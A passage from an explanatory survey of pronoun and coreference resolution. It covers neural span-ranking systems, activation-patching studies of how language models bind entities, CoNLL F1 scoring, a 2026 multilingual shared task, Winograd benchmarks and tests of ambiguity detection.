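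Learned similarity also produces errors that rules based on matching words would avoid. In one text, the system linked "the flight attendants" to "the pilots'", probably because the words "attendants" and "pilots" have similar vectors. Another text describes smoke floats that the crews of some ships can toss out to help a rescuer locate "them". The system linked "them" to the ships, although a rescuer is more likely to be looking for the man overboard. Lee and colleagues attribute this error to the plural "them" and to the system's lack of world knowledge.

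### How far back the search goes

Comparing every stretch of words with every other quickly becomes impractical. The 17 words of the running example contain 153 possible stretches and 11,628 pairs. A text of 454 words, the average in the training data, contains more than five billion pairs.

The 2017 system ignores stretches longer than ten words, keeps only those with the highest mention scores (0.4 stretches per word of the text), and compares each one with at most the nearest K = 250 of those that remain. An average document has only about 180 left, so the last limit rarely matters except in long documents. If the remaining stretches are spread evenly, 250 of them cover about 625 words. In the forty-page version of the running example, the system would never compare "it" or "the contract" at the end with "the contract" at the start. It could link them only through mentions in between.

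Reducing K, the number of candidate antecedents considered for each mention, saves computation but shortens the distance over which a model can find an antecedent. By one estimate, 50 candidates cover only about 125 words. Lee, He and Zettlemoyer (2018, *Higher-order Coreference Resolution with Coarse-to-fine Inference*) found that cutting K from 250 to 50 lowered F1 on the development set by almost 5 points.

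Their solution was to choose the 50 candidates by a rough score instead of by distance:

> s_c(i, j) = g_i · W · g_j

Here *g* is the vector for a stretch of text and *W* is a learned table of weights. This score takes little enough computation to calculate for every pair. It is too crude to replace s_a, since doing so lowered F1 by more than 3 points, but it works well as a filter. The new system first keeps the most likely mentions. For each mention, it keeps the 50 antecedents with the highest total of the mention scores and s_c, then adds s_a for those 50 and makes its choice. With this filter, cutting K from 250 to 50 lowered F1 by less than 0.2 points, and a link could span any distance.

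The 2018 system also addressed a weakness of scoring pairs one at a time. In a dialogue, "I" can match a "you", and the same "you" can match "all of you", but "I" and "all of you" cannot refer to the same person or group. A system that judges each pair separately may put all three in one cluster. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated the scores twice. After the first round, the system mixes the vectors of each mention's likely antecedents into the mention's own vector, in proportion to their probabilities. With the invented scores above, "she" would take on mostly Marta's vector with a large share of Ines's. Later mentions would then be scored against that mixture. The second round added 0.8 points on the development set, and a third added only 0.1 more.

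### Language models have no list of candidates

A language model splits text into tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It has no explicit list of mentions, no clusters and no dummy option. Each layer updates a vector for each token, using attention to bring in information from the vectors of other tokens. In models that write from left to right, attention works only backwards. In "Marta handed Ines the contract before she left for Lisbon", the vector for "she" can therefore draw on the words before it but not on "left for Lisbon". The 2017 system read each sentence in both directions, so it could use those words when it scored "she". A left-to-right model can use them only at later tokens, perhaps not until someone asks a question.

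A language model asked "Who left for Lisbon?" might begin its reply with "Marta", "Ines", or the first word of "It is unclear". The third option is the closest equivalent to Baldwin's unresolved pronoun, but the model assigns it a probability as it does any other text. The model has no fixed threshold, like the zero in Lee and colleagues' formula, that makes it abstain when every candidate is poor. Whether it abstains depends on its training and the wording of the prompt.

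Developers can turn a language model into a coreference system by adding the parts it lacks. In *CorefInst*, Pamay Arslan, Erol and Eryiğit (2026) trained Llama 3.1 to do the task in many languages. The model receives a text in which tags already mark every mention, including places where a speaker dropped a pronoun, with a blank beside each one. It fills the blanks with cluster numbers. For the running example, a correct output would give "the contract" and "it" the same number. A program around the model copies all the other words, so the model cannot change the text. When the instructions asked only for "coreferential" mentions, models tended to put too many mentions in the same cluster. The word "coherent", which ChatGPT had suggested, was added to try to counter this.

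Long documents need another outside program. Pamay Arslan and colleagues split a text into frames and give the model two neighbouring frames at a time, so each frame appears in two successive inputs. The program uses this overlap to match the cluster numbers from one input to the next. If a contract is mentioned on page 1 and not again until page 40, the last input contains no earlier mention of it, so the program would assign it a new cluster. This limit is similar to the nearest-K rule, although the model itself might be able to read all forty pages at once.

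### Lookups inside the network

Ordinary use of a language model involves none of this scaffolding, so researchers have to study the network itself to learn how it connects one expression to another. The main technique is *activation patching*, which involves running the model on two texts, copying some of the internal vectors from one run into the other, and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, those vectors carried information that the answer depended on.

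Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used this technique on short texts such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer "Which city does Bob live in?", a model has to keep Bob attached to Thailand. They proposed that the model marks both words with a shared label, which they call a binding ID, by adding a vector to each:

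> vector for "Bob" = (content of "Bob") + (person label 2)
>
> vector for "Thailand" = (content of "Thailand") + (place label 2)

"Alice" and "France" would carry label 1. A question about Bob then leads to the place whose label matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels from 500 samples and used it to swap the labels inside LLaMA-30b, an open model from Meta, without changing the text. If their account was right, the model should now put Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. The table gives the share of answers that were still correct according to the text:

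| Change inside the model | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the labels of the places | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the labels of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of labels reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. The labels had little to do with word position, since the answers barely changed when Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people traded places. They found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, and labels taken from one task often worked in another. However, one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

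When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the two labels with vectors close to each other, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance with two options. This suggests that a model could mix up two people whose labels are too similar, even without losing track of either name, though the experiment created the confusion artificially.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) followed a lookup through the layers of a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The question is what Carla believes hers contains, and the answer is "coffee". In a second story, they reversed the order of the people and containers and changed the drinks, so that the answer was "tea" and appeared first. They copied the vector at the last token before the answer from the model's run on the second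 story into its run on the first.

After layer 56, the copy made the model answer "tea", the answer from the other story. Between layers 34 and 52, it made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in the original one. Prakash and colleagues conclude that in the middle layers the vector holds a pointer meaning roughly "the first drink", which the model then uses to retrieve the word from the text. They call this a *lookback*, and they found supporting evidence in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.

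They suggest that a model may learn to work this way because it processes a text before it receives any question about it, so it stores information beside markers that a later question can use. In a sentence like the one about Marta and Ines, the model may leave "she" partly unresolved and resolve it fully only when a question requires it, though none of these experiments tested that.

Prakash and colleagues tested a case similar to a pronoun with no antecedent. They told the model to answer "unknown" if a character was unaware of something, and it gave that answer when asked about a person who did not appear in the story. When they copied in vectors from a story that did include the person, the model named a drink instead. The model could therefore use the absence of a match, at least when the prompt had told it what to say in such cases.

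Two or three people are easy to keep apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They designed pairs of texts to separate three ways of finding an answer:

> Text A: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
>
> Text B: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

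Copying the last token's vector from text B into text A gives a different answer depending on what the vector contains:

| What the vector contains | Answer to the question in text A |
|---|---|
| A position ("the second pair") | jam |
| The name in the question ("Ann") | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself ("pie") | pie |

Earlier work had mainly found evidence of the positional method. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this method determined the answer by itself only near the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of a 20-group list, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Gemma-2-2b, the smallest model. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, so the position signal seemed to be imprecise rather than absent. The other two methods gave more precise signals and compensated for much of this imprecision.

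The dominant mechanism depended on the order of words within a group, because attention works only backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can include information about "Tim", so a question about Tim can find the drink through his name. The vector for "Tim" cannot include information about "tea", which comes later, so "Who loves tea?" relies more on a pointer to the answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that the pointer was different from the answer by using a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. Copying the vector from the second text into the first at the layer just before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to in the first text. Copying it one layer later did, because the vector then contained the word itself.

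They combined the three methods in a formula that scores each group *i*:

> score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The first term is a bell curve around the position *i_P*, and its width σ is greatest for positions in the middle of the list. The other terms add a fixed amount to the single group that the name or the pointer picks out. The weights *w* depend on where those groups are. The formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group equal probability.

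Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the signal from the name weakened in Gemma-2-2b, and the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this might explain why language models often struggle with information in the middle of a long text. If references to documents work the same way, a model asked about the eleventh of twenty contracts may answer about the tenth or twelfth.

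These experiments provide more evidence about names than about pronouns. Their questions name the person or thing they ask about, and the texts state most of the connections directly. In the running example, the text answers "Who left for Lisbon?" only with "she", so the model must also link "she" to Marta or Ines. None of the three studies isolated that step. The stories that Prakash and colleagues used do contain a pronoun, since each character picks up a container and "fills it" with a drink, and the model must connect "it" to the container to answer correctly. But each "it" has an obvious antecedent a few words earlier, and the researchers traced the people, containers and drinks instead of the pronoun.

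### Inspecting the choice

The designs differ in how easily someone can find the cause of a wrong answer. If Hobbs's algorithm picks the wrong woman in the Lisbon example, anyone can retrace the search and see that it stopped at Marta before reaching Ines. If the 2017 system does not link "it" to "the contract", its scores show whether it failed to recognise one of the mentions or recognised both and scored them as a poor match. A score of 60% against 37% could also be a sign that the pronoun is ambiguous, though the scores are only as reliable as the training behind them.

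A language model produces no such record. A user can ask it "Who does 'she' refer to?", but the reply is a new prediction and may not match the reading behind an earlier answer. For example, a model could write a summary in which Marta goes to Lisbon, then correctly answer that "she" is ambiguous.

Patching gives more direct evidence, but it requires access to the model's internals and carefully matched pairs of texts. It also works best on tasks that the model can already do. Prakash and colleagues ran their main experiments on 80 samples that the model had answered correctly, so their results explain successful lookups better than failed ones. All the models in the three studies have weights that anyone can download. With a closed model such as Claude or GPT, outside researchers can usually see only its answers, so they have to write questions whose answers reveal which antecedent the model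 chose.

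## Benchmark scores on annotated text and on Winograd sentences

Researchers have two main ways to measure how well a system resolves references. They can give it a whole text and compare the expressions it groups as referring to the same thing with the groups that human annotators marked, or they can give it a short passage with one difficult pronoun and ask which of two candidates the pronoun refers to. Language models have done well on the short passages for several years. In a 2026 comparison on whole texts, the best of them still scored slightly below systems built for coreference.

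### How CoNLL F1 works

OntoNotes, the standard collection of annotated English, includes news, conversations and web pages. In one sentence, which Porada uses as an example, scientists are convinced that "they" will identify an airman and return him to his family, wherever "they" might be. The annotators linked the first "they" to the scientists and the second to the family. Developers usually train a system on 1,940 OntoNotes texts and test it on 348 others. The annotators did not mark singletons, which are entities that a text mentions only once.

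The usual score is CoNLL F1, the average of three measures called MUC, B³ and CEAF-e. This invented passage has six mentions of two people:

> Marta (a) unlocked her (b) office. Ines (e) hung up her (f) coat and took the spare chair. Then she (c) sat down behind her (d) desk.

Ines already has a chair, so "she" is Marta. The correct clusters are {a, b, c, d} for Marta and {e, f} for Ines. Suppose a system links "she" to Ines, the nearer of the two, and then links "her" in "her desk" to "she". It returns {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}, which contain one wrong link.

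MUC counts the links between mentions. A cluster of four mentions needs three links and a cluster of two needs one, so the correct answer contains four. The system split Marta's cluster into two pieces, which loses one link, so its recall is 3/4. The system's own clusters also contain four links, but one wrongly joins Marta's mentions to Ines's, so its precision is also 3/4. Its F1 is therefore 0.75.

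B³ computes recall and precision for each mention. Recall is the share of the mention's true cluster that the system grouped with it, and precision is the share of the system's cluster that belongs with it. Both counts include the mention itself.

| Mentions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| c, d | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| e, f | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

CEAF-e compares whole entities. It pairs each correct cluster with at most one of the system's clusters, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity:

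> similarity = 2 × (mentions in common) / (mentions in one cluster + mentions in the other)

Here {a, b, c, d} goes with {a, b}, and {e, f} goes with {c, d, e, f}. Each pair has a similarity of 4/6. Recall is the total similarity divided by the number of correct clusters, and precision is the total divided by the number of clusters the system returned. There are two of each, so recall and precision are both 0.67.

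The average of 0.75, 0.67 and 0.67 is 0.69, which papers usually write as 69. The system linked three of the four pronouns, or 75%, to the right earlier word, so the score is not the percentage of pronouns it got right. A model with these clusters would correctly identify the office as Marta's but, because of the one wrong link, would place Ines behind the desk instead of Marta.

The score can also be higher for the worse reading. A system that put all six mentions in one cluster, as if Marta and Ines were the same person, would get 0.89 on MUC, 0.71 on B³ and 0.53 on CEAF-e. The average would be 0.71, slightly higher than for the system that made one mistake. MUC penalises merged clusters lightly, and averaging it with the other two measures only partly corrects for that.

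### The 2026 shared task

In a shared task, several teams build systems for the same problem and the organisers score them on the same texts. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report on ten systems and 27 datasets in 19 languages. The texts include news, novels, Wikipedia articles, conversations and ancient translations of the Bible. Each system had to find the mentions itself and group them. In languages such as Czech and Spanish, it also had to mark where a pronoun had been dropped. The final score is the average CoNLL F1 over the datasets, so a small Latin corpus counts as much as a large Czech one.

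| System | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipeEnsemble | seven copies of a network that scores possible antecedents | 77.1 |
| LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 74.3 |
| UWB | mainly Gemma 3, fine-tuned | 73.8 |
| PortNLP | Qwen 3 (14 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 68.7 |
| Baseline | the 2017 design by Lee and colleagues, with a multilingual network | 54.5 |
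| Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, given instructions and examples | 46.2 |

The fine-tuned models are existing language models that the team trained further on the annotated texts. They write out the text with cluster labels added, while CorPipe calculates a probability for each possible link, much as the 2017 system did. CorPipe's seven copies have about 42 billion parameters in total, and each starts from a pretrained network. A single copy, with about 6 billion parameters, scored 76.2, higher than the fine-tuned Gemma models.

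The best language model trailed the best system of the older type by 13 points in 2025 and by less than 3 in 2026. The datasets changed between the two years, so the raw scores are not directly comparable, but the organisers train the same baseline design every year. The best language model beat that baseline by 12% in 2025 and by 36% in 2026. Other systems beat CorPipe's on seven of the 27 datasets. On Ancient Hebrew, for example, LatticeNLP beat them by 5.3 points.

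Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the team that used it did not train it. The prompt described how to annotate and, for nearly every corpus, included three examples of up to 500 words. Much of the model's low score came from mentions it did not mark, since a system gets no credit for linking a pronoun it has not marked. On average it found 54% of the mentions in the annotated data, compared with 87% for CorPipeEnsemble.

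Claude did especially badly on dropped pronouns, which were scored separately. Its F1 on these was 5 in Spanish and 7 in Polish, while LatticeNLP got 89 and 87. Claude was much closer to the baseline on LitBank, a collection of extracts from English novels, where it scored 63.0 against 66.2. On Ancient Hebrew, which has a small training set, it beat the baseline by 61.4 to 31.7. These differences suggest that Claude's average depends more on how well it followed each corpus's conventions than on how well it understood the texts.

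A stronger model with more examples did better. *Few-Shot Multilingual Coreference Resolution Using Long-Context Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.7 in the 2025 task, compared with 56.0 for the baseline. Its score rose significantly with more examples in the prompt. All the language models in the 2026 task came out in 2025 or earlier, so the 2026 results probably understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

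### Low scores without misread pronouns

A system gets credit only for matching the annotators, and each corpus has its own annotation rules. LitBank covers six types of entity, which do not include contracts. If the sentences about Marta, Ines and Lisbon appeared there, a system that correctly linked "it" to "the contract" would lose precision, because the annotators would have marked neither expression. In some corpora of ancient Bible translations, annotators linked mentions only within a window of 13 sentences, so a system that correctly linked two mentions further apart would also lose points.

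Errors in the data can affect scores more than differences in the rules. The baseline scored only 6.8 on the Latin corpus, which was new in 2026. Novák and colleagues later found that the program used to convert the corpus to the common format had ignored one of the corpus's two ways of recording clusters. After they fixed this, the baseline reached 37 in a preliminary test.

Systems can also score low on text annotated under the same rules as their training data. Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024), in *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, trained several dedicated systems on OntoNotes and gave four of them the same underlying language model. Those four scored between 80.5 and 81.7 on OntoNotes but only about 66 on OntoGUM, which follows the OntoNotes rules and adds genres such as web forums and video blogs. The oldest of the four, based on the 2018 system by Lee, He and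 Zettlemoyer, did best on OntoGUM. Much of the apparent progress since 2018 had come from better underlying language models rather than better coreference designs.

Systems can also lose points over where a mention begins and ends. In the phrase "a young man of large fortune from the north of England", from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, one dataset marks only "man", while the OntoNotes rules require the whole phrase. The 2026 task avoided most of this problem by counting two mentions as the same if they had the same main word. When Novák and colleagues required the exact phrase instead, LatticeNLP's score fell from 74.3 to 41.8 and UWB's from 73.8 to 40.8. Both teams had trained their models to label only the main word, so these drops reflect their choice of format.

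Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* that the treatment of singletons can change a score by more than 10 points in corpora that mark them. They also corrected a 2024 evaluation by Gan, Poesio and Yu that had not excluded expressions that refer to nothing, such as "it" in "it is raining". Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare even when both use the same dataset and call the measure CoNLL F1.

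### Invented text in the output

A fine-tuned model usually has to copy a text while adding labels to it, and it sometimes makes errors such as leaving out a bracket, changing a word or repeating a phrase. Gan and colleagues give the example of a list that begins with a candle and a wall, which a model might copy as "a candle a candle a wall". The scoring program then cannot match each candle in the output to the right words in the original. The organisers of the shared task supplied a tool that repairs brackets and aligns the output with the original text.

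Gan and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, to fill in cluster numbers in a text where the mentions were already marked. The score was about 89 without the outputs that contained invented text and 59 with them. They found that the code behind an earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?* (2023), left out such outputs. A published score can therefore depend heavily on how researchers handle copying errors.

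Llama copied 97% of the OntoNotes texts exactly, but only 62.5% of those in TRAINS, a small collection of dialogues. Gan and colleagues eliminated copying errors by asking for one cluster number at a time, so the model never had to copy the text. This did not consistently improve coreference scores, which changed by at most 3 points and fell for Qwen on three of the four datasets.

A follow-up by Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025), *Low-Hallucination and Efficient Coreference Resolution with LLMs*, uses constrained decoding, which limits the tokens a model can write next. These methods prevent errors in labelled copies of a document. Such errors have little to do with ordinary questions, because a user who asks who went to Lisbon does not need a labelled copy.

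Marking the mentions in advance makes the task much easier. With marked mentions, the small Llama model scored about 95 on OntoNotes. Link-Append, a dedicated system with 13 billion parameters that has to find its own mentions, scored 83.3. The comparison favors Llama because OntoNotes marks only expressions that share a referent with another expression, so the marks provide part of the answer.

### Winograd sentences

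Testing a model on Winograd sentences avoids these problems with mentions and formats because each question is about a single pronoun. The sentences are named after Terry Winograd and come in pairs with almost the same wording, such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset."

"He" refers to Jim in the first sentence and to Kevin in the second. The grammar is identical and both names are singular and masculine, so only the meaning of the verb shows which man is meant. Hobbs's algorithm would choose Jim both times because Jim is the subject, so it would get half of such sentences right, which is no better than chance.

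The Winograd Schema Challenge, published in 2012, has 273 such problems. Winogrande is a larger collection in the same style. In one of its sentences, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time to get ready for school. Porada points out that choosing Robert amounts to judging that the late riser is more plausibly the one short of time.

Researchers hoped that solving Winograd sentences would require common sense. Language models eventually did so well that some of the challenge's creators declared it solved in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). This success may not show that the models have common sense, however. In a separate test of how consistently models judge the plausibility of events, Porada found that a model could rate a person breathing as highly plausible but a dentist breathing as implausible. Those experiments used older models such as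 RoBERTa, so current models may be more consistent.

### Pronouns from ordinary text

Winograd sentences are meant to be harder than ordinary pronouns, so it seems natural to expect that a system that does better on them will also do better on ordinary text. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, call this the *challenge set assumption*. If U(θ, C) is the accuracy of system θ on the challenge set C, and D is another set of pronoun problems, the assumption is

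> U(θ, C) > U(φ, C) ⟹ U(θ, D) > U(φ, D)

In words, if θ beats φ on the hard sentences, it also beats φ on the others. To test this, Porada and Cheung converted 11 datasets to the same format, in which each pronoun has one correct antecedent and one wrong candidate. They compared Maverick, a dedicated system trained on OntoNotes, with Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 language model given 32 solved examples in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of pronouns that each resolved correctly on ten of the datasets. Guessing would give 50%.

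| Dataset | Text | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | news, conversations, web pages | 96 | 87 |
| OntoGUM | many genres, including forums and video blogs | 90 | 84 |
| PreCo | English exams | 94 | 88 |
| ARRAU | news and conversations | 90 | 87 |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 88 | 77 |
| KnowRef | altered sentences from web forums | 87 | 73 |
| DPR | sentences similar to Winograd's | 78 | 82 |
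| SuperGLUE WSC | a modified version of the challenge | 73 | 77 |
| WSC 273 | the original challenge | 71 | 82 |
| Winogrande (people only) | sentences in the Winograd style | 60 | 80 |

Llama did better on all four sets of constructed sentences, and Maverick did better on all five sets of ordinary text. Maverick also did better on KnowRef, which falls in between because it consists of altered real forum posts. The assumption therefore fails for this pair of systems. It held when Porada and Cheung compared language models with an older rule-based program, since the models generally did better on both kinds of text.

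The 9-point gap on OntoNotes overstates Maverick's advantage because Maverick was trained on OntoNotes, whose training and test texts share much of their vocabulary. A version of Maverick trained on PreCo scored only 71% on OntoNotes, compared with Llama's 87%. But the version trained on OntoNotes also beat Llama on PreCo, ARRAU and GAP, which it was not trained on, so familiarity with the test data cannot fully explain its lead.

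Another possibility is that Llama had seen the Winograd sentences before. By one estimate, up to 30% of the challenge's test problems may appear in the training data of Llama and other models. However, the estimate for Winogrande is close to zero, and Llama was 20 points ahead of Maverick there.

Porada and Cheung also tested whether Llama was failing to use simple clues in ordinary text, such as gender and number, which never help with a Winograd sentence. They added the correct gender of each candidate to the prompt, in statements such as "The grammatical gender of 'Jim' is male." On ARRAU's development texts, accuracy rose only from 86% to 87%. Adding the number, the type of entity or the distance between the mentions did not help. When they added the right answer, accuracy was 99%, so Llama could use such statements when they determined the answer.

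They find it plausible, though they did not test it, that Winograd sentences suit the way language models learn. A model trained to predict text can replace "he" with "Jim" and then with "Kevin", and choose the more probable sentence. In ordinary text, the most probable replacement for a pronoun is not always its antecedent.

The two systems also made different mistakes. Porada and Cheung combined them by using Maverick's answer for a pronoun if Maverick found more than two mentions of the entity, and Llama's answer otherwise. The combination matched or beat the better system on eight of the ten datasets. On GAP, it reached 91%, compared with 88% for Maverick and 77% for Llama. Maverick was relatively good with entities mentioned often, and Llama with those mentioned rarely. Llama's weakness may matter more in practice, because users probably ask more often about the main people in a document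 than about those who appear once.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When a prompt from earlier research asked a language model to write the antecedent in its own words instead of choosing between marked candidates, the model did well on some Winograd datasets but was close to chance on OntoNotes, OntoGUM, PreCo and ARRAU. Porada and Cheung suggest that the model may have had trouble producing the exact phrase that the annotators marked. They also expect accuracy to rise with model size, so Llama's results probably understate how well current models can resolve the same pronouns.

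Llama's error rate ranged from 12% on PreCo to 27% on KnowRef, but these figures are not estimates of how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer because of a pronoun. In the ordinary texts, Porada and Cheung kept a pronoun only if its sentence and the two before it contained a single antecedent and at least one other candidate. This removed pronouns with no other candidate, which are easy, and pronouns whose antecedent was further back, which may be hard. One of the two options was always right, so the benchmark did not test whether the model could detect a missing antecedent.

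Only part of the Lisbon example would fit this design. "The firm" would not appear because it is not a pronoun. "It" could appear, but the rival candidate would be one of the women, not Lisbon, because the text mentions the city only once. "She" could appear only if an annotator had settled on Marta or Ines, and a model that chose the other woman or treated the pronoun as ambiguous would get no credit.

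## Controlled tests with ambiguous pronouns

A benchmark that accepts only one antecedent per pronoun cannot show whether a model notices a second plausible one. *AmbiCoref* (Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar, 2023) tests this with a dataset of sentence pairs that differ only in a verb phrase. The wording favours one person in the clear sentence and leaves the choice open in the ambiguous one. The last column gives the share of human judgements that picked the intended person in clear sentences of each kind.

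| Clear sentence (intended antecedent) | Ambiguous sentence | Picked the intended person |
|---|---|---|
| Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian. (Emily) | Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian. | 83% |
| The aunt told Sarah that the daughter met with her. (the aunt) | The aunt told Sarah that the daughter liked her. | 92% |
| Abby called Jane because she wanted to apologize. (Abby) | Abby called Jane because she is leaving soon. | 86% |
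| Daniel baked the boy a cake after he asked for one. (the boy) | Daniel baked the boy a cake before he had lunch. | 68% |

If Jessica had seen Brian, she would already know, so Emily would have little reason to tell her. But Jessica might not know that she had bored Brian, so the "she" in "she bored Brian" could refer to either woman. The running example about Marta and Ines has the same form as the ambiguous sentence about Daniel.

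Yuan and colleagues picked the verbs by hand from VerbNet, a database that groups English verbs by meaning and grammar. They filled the remaining slots with common American names and phrases such as "the aunt", which produced more than 96,000 sentences. Three crowd workers judged each of 625 of these sentences on a five-point scale from "definitely the first person" to "definitely the second", with "mostly ambiguous" in the middle. On ambiguous sentences, most workers were unsure or chose "mostly ambiguous". For sentences like the one about Daniel's lunch, their answers were spread almost evenly over the five options.

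Yuan and colleagues then ran five coreference programs on the dataset. Four of them, including a later version of the Stanford sieve, gave nearly the same mix of answers for both kinds of sentence. The fifth, based on a network called SpanBERT, changed its answers somewhat more, but often by linking the pronoun to the other person.

### People and models with the same instructions

In *Correct-Detect* (2025), Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues tested two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,930 AmbiCoref sentences, 962 of them clear and 968 ambiguous. They gave the models the same instructions the crowd workers had received and ran each model three times. The table shows how often a model gave the same answer to a sentence all three times.

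| | Clear sentences | Ambiguous sentences | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.6% | 9.4% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 23.6% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 40.4% | 3.1 |

Three random choices among five options would match 4% of the time, so people were not far above chance on the ambiguous sentences.

This comparison is rough because the human answers came from three different people, while the model answers came from one model run three times. Consistency is also an indirect measure, because a model that answered "mostly ambiguous" to every ambiguous sentence would be both perfectly consistent and right. Neither model did this. GPT-4o chose "mostly ambiguous" only slightly more often on the ambiguous sentences than on the clear ones, and Llama chose it very often on both.

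GPT-4o picked the intended person in 80% of the clear sentences, people in 77% and Llama in 43%, counting "definitely" and "probably" answers together. Llama scored low mostly because of the instructions. When Shore and colleagues gave the models only the sentence and a question such as "Who bored Brian?", Llama's accuracy on clear sentences rose to 90%, and GPT-4o's was 88%.

A third wording, "Who is 'she' referring to?", cut the accuracy of both models to about 39%. Llama sometimes answered as if the question were about identity, naming a famous person or a literary character. Adding a solved example to the prompt raised Llama's accuracy to 70% but GPT-4o's only to 45%. Asking a model what a pronoun refers to may therefore be a poor way to check its answers.

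### The trade-off between resolving and noticing

Given only the sentence and the question, the models resolved clear pronouns well but rarely identified ambiguous ones. Shore and colleagues tried five additions to the prompt that raised the possibility of ambiguity. The table gives the percentage of clear sentences each model answered correctly and the percentage of ambiguous sentences it identified as ambiguous.

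| Prompt | Llama, clear | Llama, ambiguous | GPT-4o, clear | GPT-4o, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and question only | 90 | 4 | 88 | 23 |
| Answer "ambiguous" if the question is ambiguous | 86 | 6 | 42 | 83 |
| Is there any doubt about the answer? | 85 | 4 | 35 | 80 |
| Is there enough context to answer confidently? | 61 | 44 | 37 | 90 |
| Can the ambiguity here be resolved? | 64 | 25 | 5 | over 99 |
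| Reason step by step about who it could be | 43 | 75 | 17 | 93 |

No prompt made either model good at both clear and ambiguous sentences. A plain instruction to answer "ambiguous" where appropriate barely changed Llama's behaviour but made GPT-4o call most clear sentences ambiguous. The most extreme result, GPT-4o's 5% on clear sentences, is probably partly due to the prompt's wording, since "the ambiguity here" implies that the sentence is ambiguous.

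Adding the two scores helps separate a model's judgement from its tendency to answer "ambiguous". If a model answered "ambiguous" equally often on both kinds of sentence, its scores could not total more than 100. GPT-4o's best total is 127 and Llama's is 118, so both models can tell the sentences apart to some extent. But Llama's total is below 100 with four of the six prompts. Much of the prompts' effect was on how often the models chose a name.

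People scored 77 on the clear sentences and 78 on the ambiguous ones, a total of 155. But the scoring favoured them, because "probably Emily" counted as choosing Emily on a clear sentence and would have counted as hesitating on an ambiguous one. The five added prompts gave the models only two options, a name or "ambiguous". If "probably" counts as hesitation on both kinds of sentence, people score 51 and 78, a total of 129, about the same as GPT-4o's best. The evidence for a trade-off between prompts is therefore stronger than the evidence that people avoid it.

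The trade-off matters in practice because most pronouns in ordinary text are probably clear. If one pronoun in ten were ambiguous, then based on the scores above, GPT-4o would handle about 81% of pronouns properly with the plain question and about 43% with the prompt about having enough context. A standing instruction to watch for ambiguity could therefore do more harm than good, at least with that model.

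Shore and colleagues suggest that training is the cause, because common scoring methods reward a confident guess and give no credit for "I don't know". They did not test this explanation. They also tried a second dataset, in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models detected at most 21% of the ambiguous items, so there was little ambiguity detection to trade against accuracy.

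### Clear sentences that are only biased

Shore and colleagues note in a footnote that the "unambiguous" sentences are still somewhat ambiguous, and that more context could change the preferred reading. When people judged these sentences, only about half of their answers were "definitely" the intended person, and in sentences about giving something to someone, almost a third did not pick the intended person at all. A model that calls an "unambiguous" sentence ambiguous is wrong by the dataset's labels but may be giving a reasonable answer. Perfect accuracy on these sentences is therefore not a sensible goal, but a score of 5% is still poor.

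AmbiCoref's template sentences are short, stand alone and name two people of the same sex, so they lack the context that usually settles a pronoun in real text, such as the earlier sentence about Ines packing all week. The tests measure how a model behaves without such context, but not how often real text lacks it. Yuan and colleagues also note that the sentences are all in English and that the programs failed on many of the clear ones, perhaps partly because the language is unnatural.

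An advantage of templates is that the sentences in a pair are almost identical, so differences in length, topic or vocabulary are unlikely to explain a change in the answers, whereas they could in a collection of real documents.

### Gender

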